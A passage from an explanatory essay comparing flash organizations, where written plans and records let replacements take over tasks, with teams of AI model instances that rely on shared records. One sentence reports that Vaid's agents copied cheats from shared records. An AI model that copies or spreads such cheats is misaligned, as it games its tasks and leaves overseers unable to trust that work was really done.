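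### What needs people who stay

Companies also keep their employees for years, but authority to change the plan seems to depend very little on that. In flash organizations, a simple written rule gave decisions about changes to the person one level up, and this kept working when a new person took over a team. A new model instance could make each decision with the same authority, provided its input included the current plan and the reasons for it. Without the reasons, it might reverse a choice that an earlier instance had made for a good reason.

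Responsibility for the whole can also be assigned partly in writing. The safety leads tested and fixed their programs even though promotion and dismissal mean nothing to an instance. A good deal of what responsibility achieves therefore comes from making clear whose job it is to check. But an instance can't answer for a bad decision afterward. If patients die because a sepsis program fails, a person or a company has to explain why and bear the consequences.

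Written records can replace the knowledge of people who leave, at least for well-planned work. When a programmer quit a flash team, a replacement could pick up the next task from the workflow. A replacement in one of the self-managed teams had to start from scratch, because the colleagues who knew the project had gone and there was no plan. A new model instance could use the same kind of record, though shared records can also do harm, as when Vaid's agents copied cheats from them.

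Records didn't completely replace experience. Foundry prompted people to document their decisions whenever they finished a task. Leaders could have hired a stranger for each new task in about 14 minutes, but they kept rehiring people who already knew the project. Valentine and colleagues concede that work requiring years of familiarity, such as maintaining Google's huge code base, may suit an ordinary company better. A model instance can search such a code base much faster than a new employee, but it won't find the reasons for a decision if nobody recorded them.
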